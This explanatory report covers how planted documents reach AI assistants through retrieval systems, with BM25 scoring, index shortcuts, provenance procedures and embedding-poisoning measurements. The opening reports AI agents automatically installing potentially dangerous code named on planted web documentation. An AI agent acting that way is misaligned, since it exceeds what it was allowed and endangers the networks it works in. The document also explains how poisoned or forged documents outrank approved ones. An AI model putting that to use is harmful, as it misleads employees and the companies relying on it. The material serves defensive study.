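Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report on a case from August 2026, in which documentation on more than 100 websites referred to potentially dangerous code that many AI agents installed automatically. The websites were real, but Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, apparently about the same case, attributes the trick to researchers. The case is therefore partly a demonstration and isn't evidence of a criminal campaign.

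The web surveys above searched for text that addresses or commands a machine, so their counts leave out pages that only state a falsehood, such as a wrong deadline. Nobody has a comparable figure for those pages. Searching for instructions also produces false alarms. Google found that most of its initial matches were educational material about prompt injection, and Unit 42's article could also trigger a match because it opens by telling AI agents not to follow its examples.

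### An admission procedure

Phrase filters and spam scores can't establish who approved a document, so a company has to record that information as documents arrive and control who fills in the record. *Day 07｜Microsoft Foundry 的 AI Agent 攻防實戰* (大魔術熊貓工程師, 2026) describes a small synthetic index whose first version let whoever uploaded a document set its authority score and version number. A forged expense policy with an authority score of 100 ranked first, ahead of the approved one. The ranking was designed to depend on those fields, so the result doesn't measure how commercial search products behave.

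The same thing could happen in the travel example, where the policy and the note match the query equally well. If the system breaks ties using an authority field that uploaders can set, whoever uploads the note can rank it above the policy by entering a higher number. The field would then record the uploader's choice instead of the company's judgment of the document.

A sound procedure has six steps:

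1. **Name an owner for each source.** One person answers for each folder, mailbox or website in the store, decides whether it belongs there, and records who can write to it.
2. **Approve each version.** The reviewer approves an exact text, and the system stores its hash, a short code computed from the content. Changing "30" to "90" produces a different hash, so the indexer can reject the altered text.
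3. **Set authority by source.** The engineer's repaired index allows up to 100 for the official policy repository, 40 for outside files that a security reviewer has checked, and 10 for suppliers' own uploads. Even an approver can't exceed the limit.
4. **Copy the provenance onto every chunk.** Like the "draft" stamp on a report's cover page, a record attached only to the full document may never reach the model or the user.
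5. **Keep reviewed and open material in separate indexes.** The agent answers policy questions from the reviewed index and searches the open one only for tasks that need it.
6. **Check again when a page changes.** The new version stays out of the reviewed index until someone approves it.

For the travel documents, the provenance on each chunk might look like this (the values are invented):

| Field | Policy (D1) | Note (D2) |
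|---|---|---|
| Source | Finance policy folder | Staff wiki |
| Source owner | Head of finance | Wiki administrator |
| Who can write there | Three people in finance | All employees |
| Author | Finance department | One employee's account |
| Approver and date | Head of finance, March 4, 2026 | None |
| Version | 7 | 1 |
| Last changed | March 2, 2026 | June 18, 2026 |
| Hash of approved text | Stored, and matches | None |
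| Authority | 100 | 10 |
| Index | Reviewed | Open |

The note is newer, so a system that preferred recent text would choose the wrong document. The approver field identifies the right one if an approval service fills it in and uploaders can't edit it.

The rules also have to cover every way of reaching the store. In the engineer's design, the main search and the agent's policy tool go through the same approval check. If the tool could read the raw index, the agent could still retrieve the forged policy that way. Separate indexes reduce this risk, because a developer who forgets a filter on the reviewed index still exposes only reviewed documents.

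Approval doesn't replace read permissions. Another organisation's private policy still appeared in the engineer's repaired index because it had valid approval and the filter that separates organisations was not yet on. Neither a valid signature nor a matching hash proves that a document is correct.

For crawled sites, the crawler can compute a new hash on each visit and hold back any page that differs from the approved version. It should hash only the main text, or a new advertisement would send the page back for review. This check misses changes behind a link. Documentation can refer to a code package that is harmless or doesn't exist when the page is reviewed, and someone may later take control of that name without changing the page's text or hash. The company can recheck links on a schedule, or remove links and installation commands from pages that an agent will read.

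Pages from live web search can't go through the procedure because the agent reads them seconds after finding them. These pages, and any notes the agent saves after reading them, belong with the open material.

### The cost in delay and coverage

If 2,000 of a company's documents change each week and each takes three minutes to check, reviewing them all takes 100 hours a week, or two and a half full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the 100 documents that set rules or authorise payments takes five hours, but the other 1,900 then go into the open index unreviewed.

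Delays in review can also cause errors. If finance shortens the deadline from 30 days to 20 on Monday and the reviewer approves the new text on Thursday, the assistant gives the old limit for three days. The company could withdraw the old version at once, but then the assistant has no approved answer until Thursday. Withdrawal is safer when a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one. For urgent changes, the owner can get the new text approved before publishing it, so that the text and its approval reach the store together.

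Excluding external documents reduces coverage most where people need information from outsiders. Reddy and Gujral note that Microsoft's fixes reportedly included an option to keep external communications out of Copilot's context in some situations, although this means missing relevant material. An assistant without external email can't summarise a customer's complaint or find a supplier's delivery date. A company can keep those uses by letting the assistant search external email when an employee asks about it, but not when the question is about company rules.

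## How word matching scores a document

Once the 90-day note is in a store, the ranking determines whether the model reads it. Stores that match words mostly rank documents with BM25, a formula from 1994 that is still hard to beat on company documents. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 500 questions on a simulated company's 511,959 documents, including wiki pages, chats, tickets and emails. Answers based on BM25's top five chunks scored 50.5%, compared with 29.9% with a small embedding model and 30.7% with an agent that browsed the files itself.

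### The formula

BM25 scores each query word separately and adds up the results. For one word, the score is:

idf × tf × (k1 + 1) / (tf + k1 × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg))

Here idf (inverse document frequency) gives rarer words more weight, and tf (term frequency) is the number of times the word occurs in the document. L is the document's length in words, and Lavg is the average length in the index. The setting k1 controls how much repetition matters, and b controls how much length matters. Apache Lucene, an open-source search library, uses defaults of k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75 (*Class BM25Similarity*). In *Which BM25 Do You Mean?*, Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues (2020) call Lucene the de facto foundation for search applications in industry.

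A query word that isn't in a document adds nothing to that document's score, so the engine has to score only the documents in the query words' posting lists.

### Rarity, repetition and length

Lucene computes the rarity weight from N, the number of documents in the index, and df, the number that contain the word:

idf = ln(1 + (N − df + 0.5) / (df + 0.5))

In an index of 10,000 documents, the weights are:

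| Documents containing the word | idf |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.80 |
| 10 | 6.86 |
| 100 | 4.60 |
| 5,000 | 0.69 |
| 9,000 | 0.11 |

The weight estimates how strongly a word's presence suggests that a document is relevant. *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* (Robertson and Zaragoza, 2009) explains that an engine with no user feedback treats the whole collection as irrelevant for this estimate, so a word found in half of the documents is weak evidence. In the original formula, which lacks the added 1, the weight is negative for any word that occurs in more than half of the documents.

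Each repetition of a word raises the score by less than the one before. In a document of average length, one occurrence multiplies the idf by 1.00, three by 1.57 and ten by 1.96. The multiplier stays below 2.20 however often the word occurs. Robertson and Zaragoza call this saturation and derive it from the idea that a document either is or isn't about the concept a word names. Repeating "travel" makes it more certain that a document is about travel, but once that is nearly certain, further repetition adds almost nothing to the score.

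Word counts need to be corrected for document length because longer documents contain more words of every kind. Robertson and Zaragoza write that an author may use more words to say the same thing, in which case the engine should divide the counts by the length, or may cover more material, in which case it should leave them alone. The setting b controls the amount of correction, from none (b = 0) to full (b = 1). At b = 0.75, one occurrence counts for 1.26 in a document of half the average length and for 0.71 in one of double the average.

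The theory does not set values for k1 or b. Robertson and Zaragoza report that values of k1 between 1.2 and 2 and of b between 0.5 and 0.8 tend to work well in experiments, though the best values depend on the documents and queries. Published versions of the formula also differ, but Kamphuis and colleagues compared eight of them on three collections of news articles and found no significant difference in the quality of the results.

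### The policy against the note

The travel example has three documents, with an average length of 6.33 words. For the query "travel reimbursement rules", the policy and the note score as follows:

| | Policy (D1) | Note (D2) |
|---|---|---|
| Query words it contains | travel, reimbursement | travel, reimbursement |
| Occurrences of each | 1 | 1 |
| idf of each | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Length in words | 7 | 6 |
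| Multiplier for count and length | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Total score | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The note ranks first because it is one word shorter, so with k = 1 the assistant would tell the employee that the limit is 90 days. If the finance department had written its rule in six words, both documents would score 0.94. The original formula would rank the policy first. Both words occur in two of the three documents, so their weights are negative, and negative weights lower the shorter text's score more. That order would be correct only by chance, because none of these calculations uses the author, the approver or the date.

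Robertson and Zaragoza define a relevant document as one the user would like to be pointed to. This definition is broad enough to include truth, since users don't want a document that gives a false deadline. But BM25 estimates relevance only from word counts and lengths. It ignores word order, so "within 30 days, not 90" and "within 90 days, not 30" get the same score for every query. Robertson and Zaragoza suggest that word order matters little because a person could often judge a document's relevance even with its words scrambled, but that person couldn't tell from the scrambled words which deadline was right.

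Documents like the note are easy to find in a realistic collection. Wang and colleagues collected 326 by taking the highest-ranked candidates from word and embedding searches and having a language model keep those that covered the right subject but gave the wrong version, date or decision. In *RAGuard* (2026), planted rewrites that changed a document's meaning but kept most of its keywords barely affected BM25's ranking. This fits the formula, which scores a rewrite with the same keywords about the same as the original, so the result doesn't show that BM25 can detect false documents.

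A document's approval affects its ranking only if the designer adds a term to the scoring formula, such as a static quality score. *Efficient Query Processing for Scalable Web Search* (Tonellotto, Macdonald and Ounis, 2018) lists a precomputed importance score among the optional parts of an index.

### When two documents tie

If the policy and the note had equal scores, the engine would still have to put one first. Lucene orders tied documents by an internal number based on when each entered the index. Lin and Yang (2018) point out in *The Impact of Score Ties on Repeatability in Document Ranking* that this order is unpredictable when several threads (parts of a program running at once) add documents together. If a company rebuilt its index overnight, the assistant might answer "30 days" on Monday and "90 days" on Tuesday, even though no document had changed.

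Lin and Yang built five indexes of each of their test collections and found that ties usually changed average quality only in the fourth decimal place. Results for tweets varied more than results for news articles or web pages, because many tweets have the same length. A store of short chunks may likewise have more ties than a store of long reports. Averaging over many queries also hides the effect on a single question.

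Sorting tied documents by a permanent identifier makes their order repeatable, but it made simple queries 18% to 26% slower in Lin and Yang's tests. The order still doesn't depend on which document is correct. For tweets, Lin and Yang put the newest first, which would favour the note here. A company could put the approved document first instead.

### The searcher's own words

A question can favour the wrong document if it repeats the error. Suppose the employee has heard a rumour and asks "is the travel reimbursement limit 90 days". The word "90" occurs only in the note, so the note's score rises to 2.10, while the policy's reaches 1.03. An agent can cause the same problem if it reads the note and then searches for "90 days" to confirm it. Searching for the subject without the suspected answer avoids this.

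Some systems include possible answers in the query by design. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) describes a system that searched technical documents using the full text of each exam question and all four answer options, so the query also contained the words of the wrong options.

Agents and exam systems often send long queries that repeat words. The exam system counts each distinct query word once, while the standard method counts every occurrence. If "travel" appears in 100 of 10,000 documents and "reimbursement" in 10, their weights are 4.60 and 6.86. When a query contains "travel" three times and "reimbursement" once, the standard method gives "travel" a total weight of 13.80, about twice that of "reimbursement". Counting each word once gives "reimbursement" the greater weight. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025) compares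 the standard method with one in which each repeat of a query word adds less weight than the last, as repeats in a document do. Anyone checking a ranking needs to know which method the engine uses.

### What limits a planted document and what helps it

Saturation limits how much repeating a word can raise a document's score. A word found in half of the indexed documents can't add more than 1.52 (0.69 × 2.20), however often the document repeats it. A single use of a word found in 10 documents adds 6.86 in a document of average length. Repetition also makes the document longer, which lowers the multiplier for its other words.

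A planted document also has to share words with questions that nobody has asked yet. Sung and colleagues found that words shared with the question accounted for nearly all the damage planted documents did to BM25's rankings. For the earlier question about a train ticket, word matching would find neither the travel note nor the policy.

Good documents can outrank a planted one if there are enough of them. Suppose six of the ten documents that mention reimbursement are approved, have average length, and use both "travel" and "reimbursement" three times. Each scores 18.0, while a planted note of the same length that uses each word once scores 11.5. With k = 5, the model doesn't see the note. Adding documents can also displace correct ones. When Wang and colleagues added documents but kept the questions and relevant documents fixed, BM25's result fell from 74.7% with 1,144 documents to 50.5%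 with all 511,959.

A document that contains a rare name competes with few others when a query uses that name. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* uses the error code "TS-999" as an example. BM25 finds it by matching the exact string, while embeddings may miss it. In an index of 10,000 documents, a code that occurs in one document has about 13 times the weight of a word that occurs in half of them. If the only document with the code is a planted one, most questions that quote the code will retrieve it. The same applies to a new product's name before anyone has written the official manual.

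The index's owner can look for such gaps by counting the reviewed and unreviewed documents in the posting list for each product name, form number and error code. A term with only unreviewed documents needs an official page, even a short one. Until that page exists, the assistant could report that it has no approved source.

### How chunks change the scores

Most retrieval stores score chunks, so the formula uses each chunk's term counts and length, and the average chunk length. Splitting a document can reverse a ranking. Suppose documents average 1,000 words and chunks average 300. A 3,000-word staff handbook mentions reimbursement six times, and an unreviewed 150-word note mentions it twice.

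| What the engine scores | Length | Mentions | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole handbook | 3,000 | 6 | 1.47 |
| Whole note | 150 | 2 | 1.81 |
| Handbook chunk with all the mentions | 300 | 6 | 1.83 |
| Handbook chunk with a third of them | 300 | 2 | 1.38 |
| Note as a single chunk | 150 | 2 | 1.60 |

Among whole documents, the note ranks above the handbook because the handbook is long. After splitting, the handbook ranks higher if one chunk holds all six mentions, but not if three chunks hold two each. Being shorter than the average chunk raises the note's score, as it would for any short leftover piece of a document.

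Chunking also changes the rarity weights. If the 10,000 documents become 100,000 chunks and "reimbursement" occurs in 30 of them, its weight rises from 6.86 to 8.10. A word that appears once in each of 5,000 documents, half the total, now occurs in 5,000 of the 100,000 chunks, and its weight rises from 0.69 to 3.00. The rare word's weight falls from about ten times the common word's to less than three times. Common words in a question therefore influence the ranking more after the split.

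A carefully organised policy can rank lower because the query words end up in different chunks. If "travel" appears only in a heading and the splitter separates the heading from the paragraph on reimbursement, that paragraph scores 6.86 at average length. A note of the same length with both query words in one sentence scores 11.46. Anthropic describes the same problem with a chunk of a financial report that mentions "the company" but not its name. To fix this, Anthropic has a language model read the whole document and add 50 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of context to each chunk before indexing.

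BM25 also scores any text added to a chunk. If a company adds 75 words to its 300-word reviewed chunks but not to the others, the multiplier for a single occurrence of a query word in a reviewed chunk drops from 1.00 to about 0.91. The chunk's score rises only if the new words match the query. A record of the approver and date rarely will, so it belongs in a separate field that the engine doesn't count toward the chunk's length. If a model writes the added context from the document alone, it may also repeat claims in the document about its own authority, so details of the source should come from the provenance record.

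### Reading a score

Search engines can print the calculation behind a result. OpenSearch's *Explain API* gives an example for a word that occurs in 2 of 4 documents, where an idf of 0.693 times a count-and-length factor of 0.4545 gives a score of 0.315. The printout lists every input: the number of documents, the number containing the word, the word's count in the document, the document's length, the average length, k1 and b. The document's source is not an input. A query can also carry a boost, a multiplier that is 1 unless someone sets it.

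The factor is 0.4545 instead of 1.00 because current versions of Lucene leave out the constant k1 + 1. Apache developers proposed removing it, arguing that it is the same for every word and doesn't affect the order. A printout in Elastic's *Explain API* still includes the constant, 2.2, labeled "boost". Two engines can therefore rank documents identically even though their scores differ by a factor of 2.2.

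A fixed cut-off, such as keeping only chunks that score above 5, can stop working after a software upgrade. It also doesn't measure confidence that a chunk is relevant. Robertson and Zaragoza note that the derivation of BM25 preserves the order of documents but not the probability that each is relevant.

To find out why a wrong document ranked first, an auditor can print its score calculation and compare it line by line with the calculation for the document that should have ranked first. For the travel query, the only difference is in the document lengths, 6 and 7. Adjusting k1 or b won't solve the problem, because none of the inputs indicate which document finance approved. OpenSearch recommends printing these calculations sparingly on live systems because doing so is slow and resource-intensive.

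Lucene compresses each length into a single byte, which has only 256 possible values, so the stored lengths may differ slightly from a manual count. Kamphuis and colleagues found that this had a negligible effect on the quality of results.

In a large index, even identical copies of a document can get different scores. Search engines split large indexes into shards, parts that separate machines can search, and OpenSearch warns that shard-level statistics can cause small inaccuracies. Suppose the 10,000 documents are split evenly between two shards, with 4 of the 10 documents that mention reimbursement on the first and 6 on the second. The word's weight is 7.01 on the first shard and 6.65 on the second, so two identical copies could score differently. An auditor who sees this should check which shard each copy is on before suspecting tampering.

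## How posting-list order and shortcuts decide which documents are considered

BM25 can rank only the documents that an engine scores, and a large engine scores a small share of those that match. Pandu Nayak, then head of search quality at Google, explained why in testimony in the antitrust case on October 18, 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023, morning session), a typical query might match millions of documents, and Google has a fraction of a second to answer. It therefore retrieves tens of thousands, scores those with little computation to narrow them to several hundred, and uses its best methods only on that smaller set.

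Later steps can't rank a relevant document that the first step misses. "It's like it's not in the index," Nayak said. He also agreed with a government lawyer that a simple query could match as many as 10 million pages. If Google retrieved 50,000 of them, it would exclude 99.5% of the matching pages before ranking.

### Walking the lists

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023, afternoon session), the judge asks how the index relates to ranking. Nayak answers that the core of retrieval is "walking down the list" for each query word and "intersecting the postings list", which leaves the pages that contain all the words.

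Suppose "reimbursement" occurs in documents 5, 14 and 40, and "travel" in documents 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and 31. The engine looks for each number from the shorter list by moving forward through the longer one. It finds 5 and 14 but reaches the end without finding 40, so documents 5 and 14 contain both words. This works in a single pass only because both lists are in the same order. Tonellotto and colleagues describe skip pointers, which are stored jump points that let the engine skip parts of the longer list.

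Intersection favours documents that use all of the searcher's words. For "travel reimbursement rules", a strict intersection would return nothing from the three-document travel store, because none of the documents contains "rules". Google gets around this by expanding queries, for example from "umass" to "University of Massachusetts", according to notes of a 2025 call between Nayak and Google's expert witness, which the U.S. Department of Justice published as a trial exhibit. Other engines score any document that contains at least one query word, as in the BM25 examples above.

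Even so, the lists can be too long to finish. Nayak said that "you can't walk the lists all the way to the end", so Google sorts the index to put "the likely good pages" first. He mentioned PageRank as an order used in the past but didn't say what Google uses now. Once the engine has tens of thousands of documents, he said, "you hope that you have enough". An engine that stops partway down a list may miss the best matches, so the order of the list affects what it finds.

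### Lists in order of document number

Web search engines commonly sort posting lists by document number. This mainly saves storage space, because the engine can record the gaps between numbers instead of the numbers themselves. Documents 1000, 1003 and 1004 become 1000, 3 and 1. Numbering pages alphabetically by web address makes the gaps even smaller, since similar pages end up next to each other.

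If the engine reads these lists to the end, their order matters only for breaking ties. But if a time limit cuts the search short, the engine favours documents with low numbers, which may be the ones indexed first or the ones whose addresses come early in the alphabet. A correction added yesterday could be at the end of every list. Engineers can avoid this by numbering the documents from highest quality to lowest.

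### Shortcuts that keep the exact top-k

An engine can skip documents without losing any results if it can prove that they would score too low. One method, MaxScore, stores the highest score each word gives to any document. During a search, the engine keeps track of the k best documents so far. The lowest score among them is the threshold a new document has to beat.

In the earlier index of 10,000 documents, "travel" occurs in 100 and has a weight of 4.60, while "reimbursement" occurs in 10 and has a weight of 6.86. A word can contribute at most 2.20 times its weight, so a document that contains "travel" but not "reimbursement" can score at most 10.12. If k = 5 and the five best documents so far all score at least 11.46, the engine can ignore every remaining document that lacks "reimbursement". At least 90 of the 100 documents in the "travel" list lack it, and repeating "travel" wouldn't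 get any of them past the threshold.

WAND, short for "weak AND" or "weighted AND", uses the same limits to choose where to look next. It orders the lists by the next unread document in each and adds up their maximum scores until the total exceeds the threshold. It then jumps to the first document that could score that much. In its standard form, WAND also returns the exact top-k. A designer can make it faster by raising the threshold artificially, but it may then miss documents that belong in the top-k.

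Tonellotto and colleagues classify shortcuts by what they guarantee. Some return the same top-k in the same order as full scoring, some return the same documents in a possibly different order, and approximate ones guarantee neither. For an assistant that reads all of the top-k, the second guarantee is usually enough, because the model receives the same documents. The first two kinds don't help a planted document get into the top-k, so an auditor who finds a planted document there can look for the cause in the scoring formula.

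Exact shortcuts save the most work when a system needs only a few top documents, as agents usually do. In a 1995 test by Turtle and Flood, a version of MaxScore that handles one word at a time processed 65.2% fewer postings when finding the top 20 documents and 44.4% fewer when finding the top 1,000. Tonellotto and colleagues say most approximate methods reduce the quality of results only slightly, but a small average drop can still include losing the only approved document on a subject.

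A company with a small document store may not need a shortcut, so it has little reason to accept one that can lose documents. In a 2011 experiment at Yahoo, which Tonellotto and colleagues also report, plain scoring of an in-memory index of more than 3 million documents took less than 30 milliseconds on average, even for queries of about 58 words.

### Champion lists

Champion lists are an approximate shortcut that discards most of each posting list before anyone searches. *Computing scores in a complete search system* (2009), a textbook chapter, defines a word's champion list as the r documents with the highest weight for that word. In the simplest version, these are the documents that use the word most often. The engine pools the champion lists of the query words and scores only the documents in the pool.

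In a simple example, the query is the single word "reimbursement", the word's idf is 1, and all the documents have average length. Each document has a static quality score, which reflects how much the company trusts it and doesn't depend on the query. The chapter's simplest formula adds this score to the query score, which here is the BM25 factor for how often the word appears in the document.

| Document | Occurrences | BM25 factor | Quality | Total |
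|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved policy | 3 | 1.57 | 0.9 | 2.47 |
| B, approved FAQ page | 2 | 1.38 | 0.8 | 2.18 |
| C, unreviewed note | 6 | 1.83 | 0.1 | 1.93 |

With k = 2, an engine that scored all three documents would return A (the policy) and B (the FAQ). A champion list of the top two documents by word count holds C (the note) and A, so the model receives the note and the policy. The FAQ would score higher than the note, but the engine never scores it because the list, which was built before the search, leaves it out.

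BM25's saturation limits how much repetition adds to a score, but it gives no protection here. The note uses the word twice as often as the policy, yet its term-frequency factor is only 17% higher. A champion list takes the top documents in order, however small the gaps between them, so repetition can get a document onto the list even when it adds little to the score. If a second unreviewed note also used the word six times, the list would contain two notes and no approved document.

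Filtering out unreviewed documents after each search can't repair this. With one note in the store, the filter leaves the policy but can't bring back the FAQ. With two notes, it leaves nothing, so the assistant can't answer a question that two approved documents cover. If the company applies the same filter before it builds the champion lists, both approved documents stay available.

A champion list discards a larger share of matching documents when the word is common. Tonellotto and colleagues give 1,000 documents per word as a typical size in an early version of the method. In an index of 10,000 documents, a list of that size keeps all 10 documents that mention "reimbursement" but drops 80% of those containing a word that occurs in 5,000. A small company store may lose little, while a web index could lose nearly every match for a common word. The chapter suggests that r should be large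 compared with k and notes that it can be higher for rarer words.

Champion lists can also miss the best document for a query with several words, because that document may not be the best for any single word. Suppose the policy uses "travel" and "reimbursement" three times each, a travel diary uses "travel" six times, and a guide to claim forms uses "reimbursement" six times. With both weights set to 1, the policy scores 3.14 and the others 1.83 each. If each champion list holds one document, the lists contain the diary and the guide, and the engine never considers the policy.

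Champion lists can also speed up an exact search. Strohman and colleagues combined them with MaxScore in 2005. Scoring the champions first gives the engine a high threshold early, which lets it skip more of the full lists without losing any of the top-k documents.

### Lists in order of word weight

An engine can also sort each full posting list by word weight and decide during the search how far to read, instead of storing a separate champion list. For the one-word query, the order by count is C, A, B. The engine might stop after a fixed number of documents or when the count falls below some minimum. Either way, documents that repeat the word come first. If the weight also takes length into account, short documents benefit too.

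Because each word's list now orders the documents differently, the engine can't intersect the lists in one pass. It works through one word at a time and keeps a running total for each document. The chapter recommends starting with the rarest words, which usually contribute most, and stopping once further words hardly change the totals. This favours documents that contain the query's rarest word, which is a risk when the only document containing it is a planted one, as with the error codes discussed earlier.

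### Tiered indexes

A champion list may hold fewer than k matching documents. A tiered index therefore gives the engine a second list to search if the first doesn't supply k results, and can add more tiers after that. In the textbook chapter's example, the first tier contains only documents that use a word more than 20 times, and the second contains those that use it more than 10 times.

These thresholds suit long documents better than chunks. A 300-word chunk would have to use a word more than once every 15 words to reach the first tier, and few ordinary passages repeat a word that often. A first tier built this way from chunks would therefore be mostly lists, tables and unusually repetitive text.

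For the reimbursement query, suppose the first tier requires more than five occurrences and the second more than one. Only the note is in the first tier. With k = 1, the engine stops after finding the note, so the model reads only that. With k = 2, the engine must also search the second tier, where it finds the policy and the FAQ, which both outscore the note. Reducing k can therefore make the answer worse, even though the scoring formula ranks the policy first.

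The chapter also describes a design that combines word counts with quality. Each word has a "high" list of the documents that use it most and a "low" list of the rest, both sorted by quality. If the high list holds two documents, the policy and the note, the engine gets its k = 2 results there and never opens the low list, which contains the FAQ. Sorting by quality doesn't help a document that missed the high list because of its word count.

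Google's tiers depend on expected demand and freshness, but a company could define its own by review status, with approved documents in the first tier and everything else in the second. The reimbursement query then returns the policy and the FAQ when k = 2. When k = 5, only two approved documents match, so the engine moves on to the second tier and returns the note as well. To prevent this, the company has to let the engine return fewer than k documents. The engine can then search the second tier only when no approved document matches the question, and the company can label those answers as unreviewed.

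### Lists in order of quality

If every posting list is sorted by static quality score, highest first, the engine can still intersect the lists in a single pass because they share one order, and it reaches the vetted documents first. For the reimbursement query, it scores the policy at 2.47 and the FAQ at 2.18. The next document is the note, which has a quality score of 0.1. The highest BM25 factor stored for the word is 1.83, so neither the note nor any document after it can score more than 1.93. With k = 2, the engine can stop before scoring the note and still return the exact top-k.

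A cruder rule would stop after a fixed number of documents. Suppose the store also contains an annual report with a quality of 1.0 that mentions reimbursement once. It comes first in the list despite a total of only 2.00. An engine that stopped after two documents would return the report and the policy and miss the FAQ. Stopping early in quality order favours trusted documents even when they barely deal with the subject. This would keep the note from the model, but the text it did get would probably be less useful.

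Tonellotto and colleagues describe a Bing prototype in which Microsoft engineers tested a looser stopping rule. The prototype sorted documents by static score, divided them into groups, and had several processors work through the groups in order. A processor stopped when the results were good enough and later groups were unlikely to improve on them. Response times fell by about half under low and moderate loads. This rule doesn't guarantee the exact top-k, because a skipped group could still contain a better match.

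Another way to use quality is a global champion list, which keeps, for each word, the r documents with the highest sum of quality and word weight. With r = 2, the list for "reimbursement" holds the policy and the FAQ. For one-word queries, a global champion list of k documents always gives the exact top-k, because the list and the final ranking use the same sum. For longer queries, it can drop a document that scores well for every word but isn't in the top r for any of them.

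These sums depend on the scales of the BM25 and quality scores. The reimbursement example gives the intended order because the idf is 1. With the weight of 6.86 from the larger index, the note scores 12.68, the policy 11.68 and the FAQ 10.23, so the note comes first despite its low quality. Multiplying the quality scores by 5 restores the intended order, with 15.28 for the policy, 13.43 for the FAQ and 13.08 for the note. The textbook chapter avoids the problem by assuming that both scores lie between 0 and 1, but BM25 scores often fall outside that range. A designer who adds a quality score to BM25 has to choose its multiplier based on real scores from the index.

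The table compares the designs on the reimbursement query, using k = 2 and the totals given earlier. Its entries follow from the designs' definitions, not from measured attacks.

| Design | Documents considered | Documents the model reads | What the design favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scoring or an exact shortcut | All that could reach the top-k | A, B | Whatever the score rewards |
| Document-number order, stopped after two | The two with the lowest numbers | The same two | Often the oldest documents |
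| Champion list of two, by count | A, C | A, C | Repetition |
| Word-weight order, stopped after two | A, C | A, C | Repetition |
| High and low lists, by count | A, C | A, C | Repetition |
| Tiers by count | C, then A and B | A, B | Repetition, most of all when k is small |
| Global champion list of two | A, B | A, B | Vetted documents that match the word well |
| Quality order, stopped after two | A, B | A, B | Vetted documents, even loosely relevant ones |

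### When quality scores are gamed or out of date

An index sorted by quality uses the quality scores twice, first to choose which documents to consider and then to rank them. A forged quality score therefore does more damage than it would in an engine that scores every match. If whoever uploaded the note could set its quality to 1.0, its total score would rise to 2.83, above the policy's. The note would also move to the front of every list it appears in, and an engine that stopped early might not reach the policy.

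People try to manipulate quality scores based on public behaviour. Content farms exploited Google's use of links, as described earlier, and Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are "easily manipulated", according to call notes that the U.S. Department of Justice published. Clicks can also mislead when no one is manipulating them. One early Google signal compared how often people saw a link with how often they clicked it. People tend to click whatever comes first, so the signal reinforced the existing ranking until an engineer corrected for position.

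Nayak testified that small improvements in page quality tend to do worse in live tests with users, because people miss the clickbait that Google has moved down. Google therefore relies heavily on about 16,000 human raters to judge its results using a public 160-page guide to relevance and reliability.

A company can base its quality scores on approval records instead of clicks or links. To raise a document's score, an attacker would then have to deceive an approver or break into the approval system. An approved document can still be wrong, and sorting by quality would put it at the top of the posting list.

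Quality scores can also push correct new documents down the ranking. Older pages have more clicks than new ones because they have had longer to collect them, and Nayak said that Google has to compensate for this. Approval scores can have the same effect if a new document starts with a low default. Suppose finance publishes a revised policy that uses "reimbursement" three times, and the system gives it a quality score of 0.1 until someone reviews it. Its total is 1.67, lower than the note's, and the assistant keeps answering from the old policy.

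The company can prevent this by approving new text before publication and setting its score at the same time. It should give all approved documents the same score, or one of a few fixed levels, so that an established policy doesn't outrank a new one just because it is older.

Sorted lists also delay the effect of a change in a document's score, because the engine has to move the document in the list of every word it contains, and many systems would leave that until the next rebuild. Until then, the company can keep newly approved documents in a small extra index that the engine reads in full for every query. An extra index of 50 documents would add negligible search time.

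To find out whether a shortcut is dropping documents, an engineer can run a sample of real questions twice, once normally and once with every match scored. The shortcut dropped any document that appears only in the second set of results. If most of the dropped documents are approved ones, the company should change how it cuts or orders the lists before it adjusts the scoring formula.

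## Choosing between word matching, embeddings and a combination

Every design described so far finds documents by their words, so none would find the travel policy for an employee who asks about "getting money back for a train ticket". Embedding retrieval can find it. Most makers of search software now recommend running both kinds of search and combining the results, which researchers call hybrid retrieval. The choice also affects which planted documents reach the model, because a document can rank first in one kind of search and be missing from the results of the other.

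### How embedding retrieval ranks

An embedding model converts every chunk into a vector before anyone searches, so at search time it only has to convert the question. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which the model encodes questions and documents separately, so it never processes the two together.

An inverted index returns nothing when no document contains the query words. An embedding search returns the k nearest chunks even if none is about the subject, so a designer who wants the assistant to report that it found nothing has to set a minimum similarity. Embedding models also have a maximum input length. Li and colleagues cut documents off at 512 tokens for one older model and at 8,192 for the others, and text past the cut has no effect on the vector. Large systems often use approximate nearest-neighbour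 search, which compares the question with only some of the vectors and, like the approximate posting-list shortcuts, can miss documents that belong in the top-k.

With embeddings, a document can rank well without sharing a word with the question, as long as its vector is close to the question's. Two otherwise similar chunks that say "within 30 days" and "within 90 days" will usually have similar vectors, so embeddings are no better than BM25 at telling the policy from the note. Embeddings are also harder to audit, because an engineer can print a BM25 calculation word by word, but the individual numbers in a vector have no meaning a person could check.

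Embedding rankings can also shift with the wording of a question. Li and colleagues tested this on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions that average six words. When they replaced one word of each question with a synonym, the quality of the results fell by 22% to 27%. Two employees who ask the same thing in slightly different words may therefore get different documents.

### Documents tuned to an embedding model

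Someone with a copy of an embedding model can adjust a text until its vector is close to those of the questions they want to target. Li and colleagues measured how well this works against eight models, six of them built on large language models. They assumed the worst case, an attacker with full access to the model's internals, and planted 10 or 50 documents in collections of millions. They tuned the documents on one set of questions and tested them on another.

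They measured exposure, the share of test questions for which at least one planted document ranks in the top 20. The table gives the results for 50 planted documents on three public question sets.

| Embedding model | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
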